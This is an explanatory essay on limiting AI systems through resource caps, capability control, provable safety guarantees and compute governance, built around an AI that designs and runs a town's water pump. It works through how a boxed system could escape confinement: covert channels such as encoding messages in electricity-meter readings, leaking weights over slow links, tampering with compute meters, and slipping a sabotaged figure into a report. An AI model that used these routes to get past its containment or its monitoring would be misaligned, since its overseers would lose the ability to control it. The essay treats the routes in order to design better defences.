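# Bounding an AI system's resources and reach, and the limits of impossibility guarantees

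## What it means to bound an AI system or to prove that it cannot act

Bounding an AI system means setting limits on it from outside, so that its safety depends less on what it is trying to do. A resource bound caps the computing, running time, energy or materials the system may use. Another kind of limit narrows the system's reach, which is the set of things outside itself that it can affect, directly or through people and other machines. In a different strategy, drawn from the mathematics of program correctness, engineers leave the system as capable as it is and try to prove that it cannot do some particular thing.

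The two strategies overlap, since an engineer can prove that a program never exceeds its memory limit, but they fail in different ways. A perfectly enforced limit can cap the wrong quantity, while a proof can be free of mistakes but describe a machine slightly different from the one in use.

### A pump for a town

Suppose a town asks an AI system to design a pump for its water supply and then to run it. For the design work, the town allows one day and 100 kilowatt-hours of electricity, a steady draw of just over four kilowatts, or about two electric kettles running continuously. At the end, only a report of at most one megabyte leaves the machine. In plain text, that is a million characters, about the length of a long novel. Engineers then read the report, build the pump and put the system in charge of its motor. From then on, the system outputs commands to speed up, slow down or stop the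 motor.

The one-day and 100 kilowatt-hour limits are input bounds because they cap what goes into the system's work. The megabyte limit is an output bound because it caps what comes out. Limits on reach also count as output bounds, since they fix where the outputs can go. None of the town's figures sets an outcome bound, which would cap the harm that can result in the world, for example by requiring that no water main bursts or that no household goes without water for more than six hours.

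Tight limits on an AI system's inputs and outputs don't limit its effects to the same degree. If the town has 20,000 people who each use 150 litres of water a day, and the water has to rise 50 metres, the pump needs about 410 kilowatt-hours a day before any losses. That is four times the energy the AI system used to design it, and none of it counts against the system's allowance, because it comes from the grid after the design work is over. A harmful report also takes no more resources to write than a good one. A report that rates the water main at nine bar of pressure, when the pipe can withstand only six, is as long as a correct report. Amplification, as the term is used here, means that a small action releases a large effect by drawing on energy, machines or people already in the world.

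So a resource bound implies an outcome bound only with a further premise. Let *r* be the resources the system uses and *h* the harm that follows. A ceiling *r* ≤ *R* caps the harm only if *h* ≤ *f*(*r*) for some known increasing function *f*, in which case *h* ≤ *f*(*R*). Engineers in some fields know *f* at least roughly, and the idea of making things safe by limiting them came from one of those fields.

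### Inherently safer plants

The preference for removing a hazard over managing it is old. AIChE's *Apply Inherently Safer Design Concepts to Existing Facilities* illustrates this with a village near a river, which can build on high ground instead of building dikes. Chemical engineers began to treat the preference as a discipline after 1974, when a vapour cloud exploded at Flixborough in England. The vapour had leaked from a plant that oxidised cyclohexane, a flammable liquid. Each pass through the process converted only a little of the cyclohexane, so the plant had to hold and recirculate a large amount of it, hot and under pressure.

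Trevor Kletz, of the chemical company ICI, drew the lesson in a 1977 lecture called "What You Don't Have, Can't Leak". Kletz writes in *Inherently Safer Plants* that the best protection against a leak is to use so little hazardous material that it hardly matters if all of it escapes. The toxic gas in the 1984 disaster at Bhopal in India was methyl isocyanate, which the plant made only to turn into something else. Storing it was convenient but not essential. If the plant had used up the gas as it was made, a broken pipe could have released a few kilograms at most, according to Chemical Processing's *Fast Facts Podcast*, whereas the storage tank could release a hundred tons.

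In this case, a bound on the input is also a bound on the outcome, because the gas in the tank causes the damage. Even a skilled and malicious operator could not poison a city with three kilograms of it.

In a primer for the American Institute of Chemical Engineers (AIChE, 2012), Dennis Hendershot sorts safety measures into four classes, which the pump can illustrate. An inherent measure changes the process to remove the hazard or make it much smaller. For example, the town could buy a pump that cannot exceed five and a half bar even at full speed with its outlet shut. A passive measure, such as a thicker pipe, works without any device having to act. An active measure might be a gauge that cuts the power at six bar, and a procedural measure might be an instruction to the night shift to watch the gauge. With the weaker pump, the AI system's commands hardly matter for this hazard. Kletz gives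 an example even closer to the town's case. Waterworks have used sulphuric acid to adjust the acidity of drinking water, but a faulty controller can add too much. Carbon dioxide does the same job without the risk of an overdose, because the excess does not dissolve.

Kletz denies that inherently safer design guarantees complete safety. The AIChE primer adds that a process is inherently safer only with respect to a particular hazard, and that a change which reduces one hazard may raise another, just as the weak pump may leave the top of the town without water during a fire. The primer also cautions that the property that makes a material dangerous is sometimes what makes it useful. Petrol, for example, is useful because it burns. This caution applies to AI almost word for word.

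*f* carries over badly to AI systems. An AI system does most of its damage with things it does not hold, such as the town's electricity and pipes and the engineers who trust the report. Keeping its own inventory small therefore limits the worst case much less than keeping a tank small does.

### Capability control

The philosopher Nick Bostrom applied a similar list of measures to AI in his 2014 book *Superintelligence*, which is about machines far more capable than any human. He divided the ways of controlling such a machine into two classes. Motivation selection means trying to give the machine goals that suit human interests. Capability control means limiting what it can do, without changing its goals.

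*Superintelligence Cannot be Contained* (Alfonseca, Cebrian and colleagues, 2021) lists four kinds of capability control. Boxing contains the machine physically or informationally and limits its sensors and actuators. Stunting runs it on inferior hardware or with inferior data. Tripwires shut it down automatically if it becomes too dangerous. Incentives make it depend on a reward that humans control.

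In the terms used here, stunting is mostly a resource bound and boxing is a limit on reach. A tripwire limits nothing until it fires, so its value depends on whether it fires early enough. Incentives fit awkwardly in the class because they change which actions benefit the machine without changing which actions it can take.

*Superintelligence 13*, part of an online reading guide to Bostrom's book, summarises his concerns about each method. A boxed machine has to interact with the world to be useful, small interactions are hard to eliminate, and a strong system may infer a great deal from very little information. A machine stunted enough to be safe may be too weak to be useful. The guide adds that boxing, stunting and tripwires all seem to stall a powerful system without giving anyone a safe way to use its full ability, and that someone less careful may meanwhile build one without limits.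 It also suggests that this view may be too pessimistic, since a controlled system might still do useful work or help its makers reach a more stable position.

The pump's design stage is about as pure an example of a boxed system as there is. It resembles an oracle, the literature's term for an AI that acts on the world only by answering questions. *Thinking inside the box* (Armstrong, Sandberg and Bostrom, 2012) concluded that even this narrow arrangement presents considerable challenges.

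### Constraints that someone can prove

Bostrom's methods are mostly things to build, but a year before his book appeared, the computer scientist Omohundro (2013), in *We can build safe systems using mathematical proof*, asked which limits a designer could prove as theorems. He named four for early systems: the system runs only on specified hardware, uses only specified resources, shuts down reliably in specified conditions, and limits its own self-improvement so that the other three constraints survive each change. As a fallback, he suggested that a system should switch itself off whenever its surroundings move outside tightly specified bounds.

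An earlier version of the list, by Omohundro (2011), in *Design Principles for Safe AGI*, has a further item, which requires any computation that the program starts to obey the same constraints. Without it, a program could stay within its memory limit but start a second program that had no limit.

All of these constraints apply to the machine, and none directly rules out harm, so a pump controller could satisfy every one of them and still flood a street. This follows from what Omohundro thought could be proved at the time. He argued that engineers can constrain a purely digital system exactly but a physical system only probabilistically, because a cosmic ray may flip a bit of memory despite any proof. His case for the constraints was indirect. He expected systems with many different goals to seek more resources, and constraints like these would take away their means of doing so.

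Omohundro also meant the limits to be temporary. *The Safe-AI Scaffolding Strategy is a positive way forward* (Omohundro, 2013) compares them to the wooden form that masons use to support a stone arch until it can stand. Limited systems with proofs of safety would help design stronger successors with fewer limits, and prove those safe in turn. Under this plan, a resource bound has to hold long enough for people to get some useful and trustworthy work out of a limited system, but it does not have to keep a powerful one safe forever.

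### Impossible in which model?

Ten years later, the claim for proof had become much stronger. Tegmark and Omohundro (2023) write in *Provably Safe Systems* that "no matter how superintelligent an AI is", it cannot do what is provably impossible. They liken computer hardware to a law of physics if it accepts only programs with a proof of compliance, since it could no more run a forbidden program than the universe could run a perpetual motion machine.

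Most protections weaken as the adversary becomes more capable. A more skilled burglar, for example, can open more locks. A theorem does not weaken in this way, because no amount of intelligence will find an even prime number larger than two. If "the AI system never does X" were a theorem in the same sense, it would hold regardless of how intelligent the system was or what goals it had.

But a theorem about a pump, unlike the theorem about primes, applies to a description of its subject. Tegmark and Omohundro ask for precise formal models of the hardware, the adversary's capabilities and the outcomes to rule out, so any impossibility they prove is an impossibility in those models.

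Suppose the engineers put a small, ordinary program, called a governor, between the AI system and the pump's motor. The governor reads the pressure gauge and reduces any command that would raise the pressure in the main above six bar. To prove that this works, the engineers need a specification, which is an exact statement in a formal language of what must never or must always happen. Here it is "the pressure never exceeds six bar". They also need a model, which is a mathematical description of the system and its surroundings, including how motor speed changes pressure, how fast the gauge responds, and which commands can arrive. They then prove a theorem that, in this model, the specification holds for every possible sequence of commands. This theorem is an impossibility guarantee, and because it covers every sequence, it assumes nothing about the AI system's goals or skill.

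Let *B* be the set of all histories that the model allows, *S* the set of histories that satisfy the specification, and *W* the set of histories that can occur in the real waterworks. The engineers have proved that *B* ⊆ *S*. This guarantees that the town is safe from excess pressure only if *W* ⊆ *B* as well, meaning that the model allows everything that can really happen. The proof does not establish that. If a valve slams shut, the moving water can send a pressure surge down the pipe, and if the engineers left such surges out of their equations, the main can burst even though the theorem is true. *S* must also exclude the harms that people care about, and a six-bar pressure limit does not exclude contaminated water.

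Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*, build this dependence into their definitions. They require a world model, a safety specification and a verifier, which produces a checkable guarantee that the AI system meets the specification *with respect to the world model*. The guarantee may be a proof covering all inputs or a bound on the probability of a violation. They also require the world model to cover every future effect relevant to the specification and, where feasible, to overestimate those effects. In the notation above, overestimating makes *B* deliberately too large, so that *W* is more likely to fit inside it. This makes the theorem harder to prove, because the governor must now cope with surges and gauge errors that may never occur.

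The trusted base is everything that must work as assumed for the proof to hold of the real system. For the pump, it includes the gauge, the chip that runs the governor, the program that checked the proof, and the fact that no other wire leads to the motor. The last item concerns the effect boundary, the interface through which all the system's actions on the outside world are supposed to pass.

Even for a small piece of software, the list of what must be trusted is long. *Containment Verification* (Moon and Varshney, 2026) proves properties of PocketFlow, a minimal framework through which an AI system reads files and calls tools. The proof treats the AI as a source of arbitrary actions, so the trusted base doesn't include its training or strategy. The trusted base consists of the written policy, the mapping between the abstract description and the program, the software that checks and translates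 the proof, a small piece of code that passes the AI's actions in, and the assumption that no effect bypasses the interface. The theorem doesn't cover operating system flaws, hardware faults, or side channels, which are physical or logical paths for information or influence that the designers' model leaves out.

The policy lets the AI read files only inside one folder, call only tools on an approved list, and take only a fixed number of steps. The step limit bounds resources, and the other two rules limit reach. Moon and Varshney state explicitly that the method cannot address truthfulness or manipulation, because judging them requires interpreting the output. A boundary of this kind could guarantee that the town receives one file of at most a megabyte and nothing else. But whether the pump in that file will burst the main depends on what the file contains and on whether the engineers who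 build from it notice that a six was written as a nine.

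## Limits on computing, running time and energy

The town can cheaply enforce its limits of one day and 100 kilowatt-hours by wiring a timer and an electricity meter to a switch that cuts the machine's power when either limit is reached. This works even if nobody understands what the AI system is computing or trying to achieve. It is much harder to choose what to measure and to know what a limit on it rules out.

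### What the meter counts and what the stop ensures

A time limit alone restricts computing very little, because an operator can add machines to do more work in the same time. An energy limit accounts for the added machines, but more efficient machines can do more work with the same energy. Most proposals for large AI systems therefore count floating-point operations (FLOP), the additions and multiplications that make up nearly all of a neural network's computing. The total is the speed in FLOP per second multiplied by the running time.

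Someone still has to decide which operations to count. If the town rents a system that a company trained last year, the 100 kilowatt-hours don't include any of the energy used to train it. *Keep the Future Human*, by the physicist Aguirre (2025), calls for a stricter tally, defined in its *Appendixes*. This tally counts every computation whose result could have changed a given output, including the training. If another AI system produced some of the training data, that system's training counts too, so a developer can't get a low figure by training a small system on a large one's answers. But the tally leaves out systems that a developer trains and then rejects, so a developer who trains a hundred systems and keeps the best one could report a hundredth of the computation.

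In Aguirre's scheme, the chips stop the run, rather than a switch as in the town's case. A remote authority licenses a certain amount of computing, and when the chips have used it up, they stop until they receive a new licence. The authority can therefore turn a system off simply by not issuing one.

Stopping a run ensures only that the machine computes nothing more. It doesn't retract a harmful report that the system has already finished. It also leaves the system's weights, the numbers that training adjusts, on the disk, where anyone with access can start another run. Ordinary training spreads copies of the weights over many chips, and Barnett (2026), in *The Closing Window*, calls verifiably deleting them an unsolved problem. A cap on one run therefore limits total computing only if the same meter covers every restart and every copy. A deadline also has a theoretical benefit, because some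 questions about programs that are undecidable in general become decidable for a program that must stop after a known number of steps.

Shutting off the AI system while it is running the pump can itself affect the pump. If the motor is at full speed when the switch cuts the system off, the motor may stay at full speed until the governor or a person slows it down.

### Training, running and copying

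Running a finished AI system, which engineers call inference, produces answers without changing the system's weights. A cap can apply to training, to each task the finished system performs, or to the number of copies running at once, and these caps constrain the system in very different ways.

By a common rule of thumb, training takes about six operations per weight for each token of data, and writing takes about two per weight for each token written. A token is a piece of text about four characters long. Suppose the town's system has 100 billion weights and was trained on ten trillion tokens. Training it took about 6 × 10²⁴ operations. Writing a report that fills the whole megabyte, or about 250,000 tokens, takes about 5 × 10¹⁶ operations, roughly a hundred-millionth as many.

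Current chips can perform up to 5 × 10²⁰ operations with 100 kilowatt-hours, enough to write ten thousand such reports. Chips seldom reach full speed when they generate text, and long documents need some extra work. But even at a tenth of full speed, the system could write a thousand drafts and keep the best. Halving its energy allowance would reduce the number of drafts it could write without reducing its knowledge.

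Training an AI system also takes far more hardware than running it. Barnett estimates that training a frontier system takes 10,000 or 100,000 GPUs (the accelerator chips on which most AI runs), while running it takes only a few. *Thoughts on hardware / compute requirements for AGI* (2023) gave 75% odds that a single gaming computer of that year could run a human-level AI at human speed, once someone knew how to build such an AI and had spent a few years making it efficient.

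A cap on the computing used to run a system does limit what it can do in some cases. Recent systems do better on hard problems when they compute for longer before answering. Barnett notes that if a dangerous ability needed a great deal of this extra computing, it might be feasible only on large clusters of chips, which are the easiest to monitor.

A per-task cap also doesn't limit the number of tasks. A company that trained a system on 100,000 GPUs and needs eight to run it can run 12,500 copies on the same hardware. How much the copies add depends on how capable each one is. Tadepalli (2026), in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, models AI research as a range of tasks that all need doing, of which AI systems can do a share *α*. The tasks that only people can do limit total output, so in this model even unlimited copies multiply research output by at most (1 − *α*)^(−1/(1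 − *σ*)), where *σ* measures how easily one task can stand in for another. With Tadepalli's value of 0.61 for *σ*, systems that can do half the tasks raise output sixfold at most, while systems that can do nine-tenths could raise it about 370-fold. A limit on copies therefore matters much more for more capable systems.

### How a fixed cap loosens

A cap limits the number of operations, but the people who set it care about ability. Each year, better methods and data reduce the computing needed to reach the same ability. If that amount halves every *h* months, then after *t* months a fixed cap allows as much ability as a cap 2^(*t*/*h*) times as large did at the start. A widely quoted figure for *h*, from the research group Epoch AI, is eight months. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* (2026) cites it alongside two other estimates, equivalent to six months and seven and a half months.

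More recent estimates give a faster fall in the computing needed for a given level of ability. In February 2026, Anson Ho's best guess in Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* was a tenfold fall every year, with an 80% range from twofold to fiftyfold. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* tracked the least computing anyone had used to match each earlier level of ability.

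| Estimate | Fall in computing needed, per year | Halving time *h* | Worth of a fixed cap after three years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI, older figure | 2.8-fold | 8 months | 23 times |
| Ho, low end | 2-fold | 12 months | 8 times |
| Ho, best guess | 10-fold | 3.6 months | 1,000 times |
| Ho, high end | 50-fold | 2.1 months | 125,000 times |
| MIRI | 60-fold | 2 months | 216,000 times |

Ho's tenfold figure is the best available, but it is a guess, as Ho acknowledges. Developers seldom publish how much computing they used, and tests of ability stop being useful too soon to show a long trend. Some trend lines are based on only a handful of systems, and a few of those imply absurd rates, such as 30,000-fold a year. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) also compared systems trained with similar amounts of computing and found that later ones were more capable.

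A cap on the size of training runs might slow the efficiency gains that erode it. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) attributes 88% of the gains it measured to two changes that save more computing the larger the training run. These were the move from an older network design, the LSTM, to the transformer, and a better balance between a system's size and the amount of data used to train it. In the paper's experiments, the modern transformer needed 6.3 times less computing than the LSTM at 10¹⁵ operations and 26 times less at 3 × 10¹⁶. Forethought's *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms* points out that most of that growth in efficiency would never have appeared if training runs had stayed the same size.

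This offers only slight reassurance to anyone setting a cap. Ho objects that the paper extrapolates across five orders of magnitude, from experiments of at most 10¹⁸ operations to runs of 10²³. Ho also notes that abilities have recently improved without much growth in training runs, which better data explains more easily. But some of that data comes from larger AI systems, and if everyone obeyed a cap, developers would have no larger systems to copy from.

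AI systems that do AI research could speed up the erosion. In Tadepalli's simulations, progress keeps accelerating without new chips or new researchers 49% of the time. The outcome depends mainly on whether each doubling of research effort yields more than one doubling of efficiency. Tadepalli's central estimate is 1.07 doublings, with a 95% range from 0.45 to 2.52, so the data hardly favour either answer. The calculation doesn't account for a shortage of computing for training and experiments, but a cap on training would create one. The 49% figure therefore applies better to a world with a fixed stock of chips than to one with an enforced training cap.

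How fast a cap loosens also depends on its unit. A cap in operations loosens only as methods and data improve, but a cap in money or energy also loosens as chips improve. *From AGI to ASI* (2026) puts the growth in computing per dollar at about 1.5-fold a year. *The Price of Progress* (2025) found that the price of running finished systems at a given level of performance fell five- to tenfold a year, and that algorithms accounted for about threefold. The town's cap of 100 kilowatt-hours would loosen as methods, data and chips improved.

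Repeatedly lowering the cap could compensate, but each reduction would extend it to smaller clusters of chips and therefore to more owners. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) concludes that monitoring must either expand over time or start out large. If the reductions continued, the cap would eventually apply to ordinary home computers.

### Energy and Landauer's bound

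Physics limits computing in a way that better chips cannot change. In 1961 Rolf Landauer, a physicist at IBM, argued that erasing one bit of information must release at least *kT* ln 2 of heat, where *k* is Boltzmann's constant and *T* is the absolute temperature. At 300 kelvin, about room temperature, this is 2.87 × 10⁻²¹ joules. The town's 100 kilowatt-hours, or 3.6 × 10⁸ joules, therefore allow at most about 1.25 × 10²⁹ erasures.

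Current chips come nowhere near this. Nvidia's H100, a widely used accelerator, draws about 700 watts and performs up to 989 trillion operations a second on 16-bit numbers. Six of them running for a day use 100.8 kilowatt-hours and perform about 5 × 10²⁰ operations.

Dividing 10²⁹ by 10²⁰ would exaggerate the gap, because 10²⁹ counts bits and 10²⁰ counts operations. Each operation passes two many-bit numbers through a network of logic gates, most of which discard information. A rough count in *AI timelines on the precipice* gives 409 elementary logical steps for adding two 32-bit numbers. If each step erases one bit, Landauer's bound permits about 3 × 10²⁶ additions for the town's energy, some 600,000 times what the six chips can do. The 409 steps are for whole numbers. Floating-point addition must also align the two numbers' scales, and multiplication needs many more gates, so the true margin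 is smaller. It would still be in the tens of thousands if an operation took 5,000 erasures.

The bound applies only to erasing information, so it doesn't strictly limit computing itself. Charles Bennett, also at IBM, showed in 1973 that a computer can in principle work in reversible steps that erase almost nothing. Physical law allows such a machine, but nobody has built a large, useful one.

The physical limit on the town's AI system is far too high to protect anyone. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, the largest training runs have probably exceeded 10²⁶ operations. With hardware near Landauer's bound, 100 kilowatt-hours might be enough to train a system of roughly that size and run it. The limit of 5 × 10²⁰ operations is much tighter, but it is based on chips now on sale and will rise with the next generation.

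The human brain supports the same point without any estimate of logic gates. It runs on about 20 watts, so 100 kilowatt-hours would power about 200 brains for a day. The energy budget is evidently enough for whatever 200 good engineers could think of in a day, whether to help or harm the town, though no existing machine comes close to the brain's efficiency. How much computing a brain does is much less certain. Forethought's *How Far Can AI Progress Before Hitting Effective Physical Limits?* puts a human lifetime of learning at 10²⁴ operations, which over thirty years is about 10¹⁵ a second, or roughly the speed of one H100. A report for Open Philanthropy gave a probability of under 10% that matching the brain takes more than 10²¹ operations a second. That estimate still allows for a requirement far beyond what the town's six chips can do.

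### Proposed ceilings and the chips to enforce them

*How to not build AGI*, in Aguirre's *Keep the Future Human*, contains the best-known proposal for hard limits. It suggests starting with limits of 10²⁷ total operations for any AI output, including the training behind it, and 10²⁰ operations per second while the system runs. No training run had reached the first limit when the essay came out in March 2025. The largest runs have been growing about fivefold a year, and at that pace they would go from 10²⁶ to 10²⁷ operations in about seventeen months.

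The speed limit is looser than it looks, since it equals about 100,000 H100s at full speed, enough to write the town's megabyte report some two thousand times a second. Aguirre intends the caps to stop a runaway to superintelligence, not to make individual tasks safe, and relies on legal liability and licensing to deal with weaker systems. Aguirre calls computing a proxy for capability, which is in turn a proxy for risk, and concedes that better algorithms may require a lower cap or make it irrelevant.

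Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025), in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, drafted a treaty with a ceiling a thousand times lower. It would ban training runs that use more than 10²⁴ operations and further training of existing systems that uses more than 10²³. Runs between 10²² and 10²⁴ would need approval and monitoring. DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese system that anyone can download, took about 4 × 10²⁴ operations to train, so the treaty would ban new training runs of a size that has already been reached. The ceiling also equals Forethought's estimate of the computation in a human lifetime of learning. If that estimate is right, a system that learned as efficiently as a person could learn as much as a person does without breaking the treaty, though present methods are too inefficient for this.

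The draft also restricts research into better algorithms, though Scher and colleagues admit that restricting research is normally a bad idea. They argue that AI ability grows through both computing and algorithms, so a limit on computing alone would still let systems improve through better algorithms. They cite a 2024 estimate by Ho and colleagues that the transformer alone reduced the computing needed by a factor of 7.2, equal to about two years of ordinary progress in one step. Another advance of this kind might come with little warning.

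The treaty would also require monitoring of any cluster larger than 16 H100s, or the equivalent in other chips. This turns a cap on total operations into a cap on speed. Sixteen H100s at full speed would take two years to reach 10²⁴ operations, though they would pass 10²² in about a week. Sixteen chips are more than enough to run a finished system, however, because they hold 1,280 gigabytes of memory and Barnett estimates that the weights of the top downloadable systems take up about 1,000 gigabytes. Scher and colleagues accept this because their treaty allows people to go on using existing systems. If a dangerous system already existed, inspectors would have to watch small clusters too, so Barnett and Scher and colleagues all want the limits in place before anyone trains one.

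Developers may exceed most legal thresholds set in operations. A 2023 US executive order, since rescinded, required developers to register systems above 10²⁶ operations but let them continue once they had. Aguirre proposes similar reporting duties starting at 10²⁵ operations, or 10¹⁸ operations per second. Such thresholds give a government information, and their effect on safety depends on how the government uses it.

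The proposals would enforce a hard cap through the chips themselves. Each AI chip would hold a secret cryptographic key and use it to sign messages that prove its identity and report its work. The authority could license computing in instalments, restrict which chips may connect to each other, and check a chip's location by timing a signed reply. No signal travels faster than light, so a chip that answers within a millisecond is at most 150 kilometres away.

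Opinions differ on how ready these mechanisms are. Aguirre says that the relevant chips already contain what a first version needs, and compares it to the way Apple locks stolen phones. Barnett thinks the mechanisms must advance beyond prototypes and demonstrations before they can withstand attacks by a state. Scher and colleagues would begin by sending inspectors to the chips, partly because an owner could decline to install the new software. Both Barnett and Scher's group have a more capable adversary in mind than a phone thief. A government that wanted to cheat might have a semiconductor laboratory, and an AI system that benefits from more computing would have its own reason to interfere with the meter.

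Proposals from late 2026 move away from limits set as a fixed number of operations. Larsen and Dean (2026), in *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, would cap the share of a company's computing that goes into making AI more capable at 15% from January 2027, with independent auditors checking the figures. They estimate that this would delay an intelligence explosion, a runaway in which AI systems rapidly improve AI, by about a year, which they expect to be too little without further policy. OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, from November 30, 2026, calls for limits on how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people. A limit on ability wouldn't weaken as algorithms improve, but it needs a trustworthy measure of ability. OpenAI also intends its limits to change over time. In a commentary with the same title, Downes (2026) called the proposal a fancy way of saying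 that there are no limits.

### Between too weak and too dangerous

Resource caps are worth having only if some amount of computing is enough for useful work but too little for disaster. Let *U* be the least computing that gives a useful system and *D* the least that gives a dangerous one. A cap *C* works if *U* ≤ *C* < *D*. Both *U* and *D* fall as methods improve. If *D* halves every *h* months, a fixed cap that works today stops working after *h* log₂(*D*/*C*) months. If a dangerous system needs a hundred times the cap today, that is about four and a half years if *h* is eight months, and two years at Ho's best guess for *h*.

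In the early 2025 essay *Bounded AI might be viable*, Mateusz conjectures that there is a "Goldilocks Zone of Capabilities", where an AI system is capable enough to be useful but not enough to be dangerous. The zone has many dimensions, one for each ability. For example, a system for drug research should be good at reading the literature and designing experiments, but poor at persuading people and copying itself to other computers. A cap on computing can't produce such a profile, because it is a single number that limits wanted and unwanted abilities together. Developers would have to shape the profile in other ways, such as leaving politics and society out of the training data.

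Mateusz's better example of such an uneven profile is AlphaFold, which predicts the shapes of proteins and does nothing else. It is safe in this respect because its makers built it for one job, and it shows that at least some valuable work lies inside the zone. Mateusz also pointed out that OpenAI's o1 could answer doctoral-level questions but couldn't play perfect noughts and crosses, and that language systems had so far had little economic effect. That evidence is now dated. Tadepalli cites measurements in which the length of task that frontier systems can complete has doubled every four to seven months. Some unevenness remains, but it doesn't always amount to weakness. On Epoch AI's *AI software progress* page, an entry from September 2026 gives OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra a record 170 for mathematics and 164 for software engineering, where it is second to a rival that scored 167.

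The main disagreement is over how much valuable work AI systems can do within such limits. Keep the Future Human's *Engineering the future* argues that people can get nearly everything they want from AI systems that lack at least one of high autonomy, high generality and high intelligence. It admits that some cures would come later, and it answers "a clear...maybe" to whether such tools are manageable, since they could still help to make weapons or manipulate people.

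AI safety research is the hardest case for the window. Omohundro planned to have limited systems help design safe successors, but Mateusz argues that people understand the field too poorly to bound a system's effects in it, and so excludes automating the research as a whole. Only subtasks that people can check would qualify. Scher and colleagues also object that early systems may be too weak to solve the problem quickly, while stronger ones bring more of the danger they are supposed to remove. *U* may therefore be larger than *D* for this research, in which case no cap would work.

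A commenter on Mateusz's essay objected that bounded systems don't stop anyone else from building unbounded ones, and that convincing the leading companies would only cause a delay until many others could build them. Mateusz replied that people's view of the risks and benefits depends partly on which kinds of AI are in wide use, so a successful bounded system might weaken the case for racing. This is reasonable, but influencing competitors in this way wouldn't prevent them from building unbounded systems.

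The upper edge is also hard to locate. Barnett writes that nobody can predict what abilities a system will have once trained, and that people may recognise a threshold only after crossing it. Mateusz proposes adding a margin so that people can notice a bad effect and interrupt the system before the effect becomes unacceptable. This suits a slow process such as drug testing better than a pressure surge, which can burst a main in less than a second.

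For the pump, there is surely a cap high enough to allow the design work but low enough to rule out clever sabotage, since engineers designed waterworks with slide rules long before they had computers. But such a cap does not prevent mistakes, and a weaker system is more likely to get the pipe's pressure rating wrong.

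## Limits on materials and on access to the outside world

Nothing the AI system computes during its day of design work affects the town until something leaves the machine. A town that can't find a safe amount of computing might therefore limit the system's reach instead. Reach is easiest to analyse as a set of channels, where a channel is any path through which the system's behaviour can affect something outside it.

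A network connection is a channel to other computers. A machine that the system controls, such as the pump's motor, is a channel to the physical world, and so is a stock of materials that the system can release, mix or order. People who read the output are also a broad channel, because they can do many things that the system can't do directly. The town leaves only the channel through readers open at the design stage, and adds the motor at the control stage.

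### The confinement problem

This list covers only the channels that the town knows about, and a computer can have many more. In *A Note on the Confinement Problem*, Lampson (1973) imagined a customer who gives confidential data to someone else's program. Existing protections could keep the program away from the customer's other files, but it might still pass on the data it had received. Lampson defined the confinement problem as how to run an arbitrary program so that it can send information to nobody except its caller. He observed that a leak usually leaves no sign, whereas a program that does its job badly leaves wrong answers as evidence.

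Some of the leaks on Lampson's list are obvious, such as writing to a file in the directory of the program's owner or keeping the data in memory until the owner next runs the program. Others are harder to spot. The owner gets a copy of the bill, so the program could encode data in the amount charged. On a system that refuses to open a file already in use, the program could open and close a shared file in a pattern, which a second program could read by trying to open the same file. The program could also alternate between heavy calculation and heavy disk use, so that another program on the same machine could read the message from changes in its own speed. Lampson called a path like this last one a covert channel because nobody meant it to carry information.

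Total isolation would solve the problem, but a program that can't call anything else, including the operating system, is of little use. Lampson proposed a more practical rule called masking, under which the caller decides what goes into each channel. For example, the caller works out the bill from published prices, and the operating system hides changes in the program's speed by slowing it down or adding unnecessary disk accesses.

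The meter that enforces the energy limit on the pump's design stage is also a covert channel. Suppose it reports to the power company every half hour, to the nearest watt-hour. A machine that draws up to 4.2 kilowatts can set each reading to any of about 2,100 values, so each reading can carry 11 bits. The day's 48 readings could carry 66 bytes, or about a dozen words, to anyone who saw them and knew the code. The town could mask this channel by adding a heater that keeps the total draw constant.

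Masking works only on channels that somebody has thought of. Lampson doubted that any rigorous method could identify every channel in a system of even moderate complexity, and he offered his examples as the full range he could think of. According to lecture slides from Purdue University, Steven Lipner replied in 1975 that designers could close the other kinds of channel with little loss of efficiency, but that closing covert channels seemed to reduce performance unreasonably. For customers who can accept some leakage, Lampson had already suggested leaving a covert channel open and limiting its capacity.

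### Capacity in bits

A channel that can deliver any one of *N* distinguishable messages in a given time carries log₂ *N* bits in that time. Its capacity is the highest rate at which it can carry bits reliably. The town's one-megabyte report holds 8 million bits.

Noise lowers a channel's capacity but seldom removes it. Suppose a covert channel sends a yes or a no ten times a second, and the receiver misreads 45% of these signals, barely better than chance. Claude Shannon showed in 1948 that such a channel has a capacity of 1 − *H*(*p*) bits per signal, where *p* is the error rate and *H*(*p*) = −*p* log₂ *p* − (1 − *p*) log₂(1 − *p*). For *p* = 0.45, the capacity is about 0.0072 bits per signal. With a good enough code, the channel could still deliver about 780 bytes a day almost without error. Lampson likewise noted that a program's effect on the speed of the system can carry data however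 small the effect is, as long as it isn't zero.

A limit on capacity protects well against harms that grow with the amount of data, such as the theft of a large file. At 10 kilobytes a second, a one-terabyte file takes about three years to copy out. The weights of the top downloadable AI systems take up about that much space, so a company that keeps its weights behind such a link has a long time to notice a theft in progress. A thief who compressed the file to a tenth of its size would need less than four months, and one who used a hundred such links at once would need twelve days. But a defender can measure how far the file compresses and how many links there are, and allow for both.

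The same link offers almost no protection against a short message. It transmits a 32-byte cryptographic key in three milliseconds and a 376-byte program in four hundredths of a second. Capacity measures how many different messages the system could have sent, regardless of their meaning. Slowing the link further doesn't help, because it delays the useful output even more than the short message. If the link took a day to transmit 376 bytes, the town would wait seven years for its report.

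### Vetting every answer

When the output is very small, people can check every possible answer in advance. An answer of *n* bits selects one of 2ⁿ outputs. With one bit, the engineers could draw up two pump designs, check that either would serve the town, and ask the AI system which is better. At worst, it would pick the less good of two acceptable designs.

With 20 bits there are 1,048,576 possible answers. An engineer who spent ten minutes on each would need about 87 working years. A simulation that took one second for each would need twelve days, but each extra bit doubles the time, so 30 bits would take 34 years. Even if English prose left only one bit of choice in each character, the million-character report would still have 2^1,000,000 possible versions, a number with 301,030 digits.

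The engineers can read the one report they receive, but this is a weaker check because it depends on their noticing what is wrong with a document that the system selected. If they have instead vetted every answer on a list, they don't need to know why the system chose the one it did.

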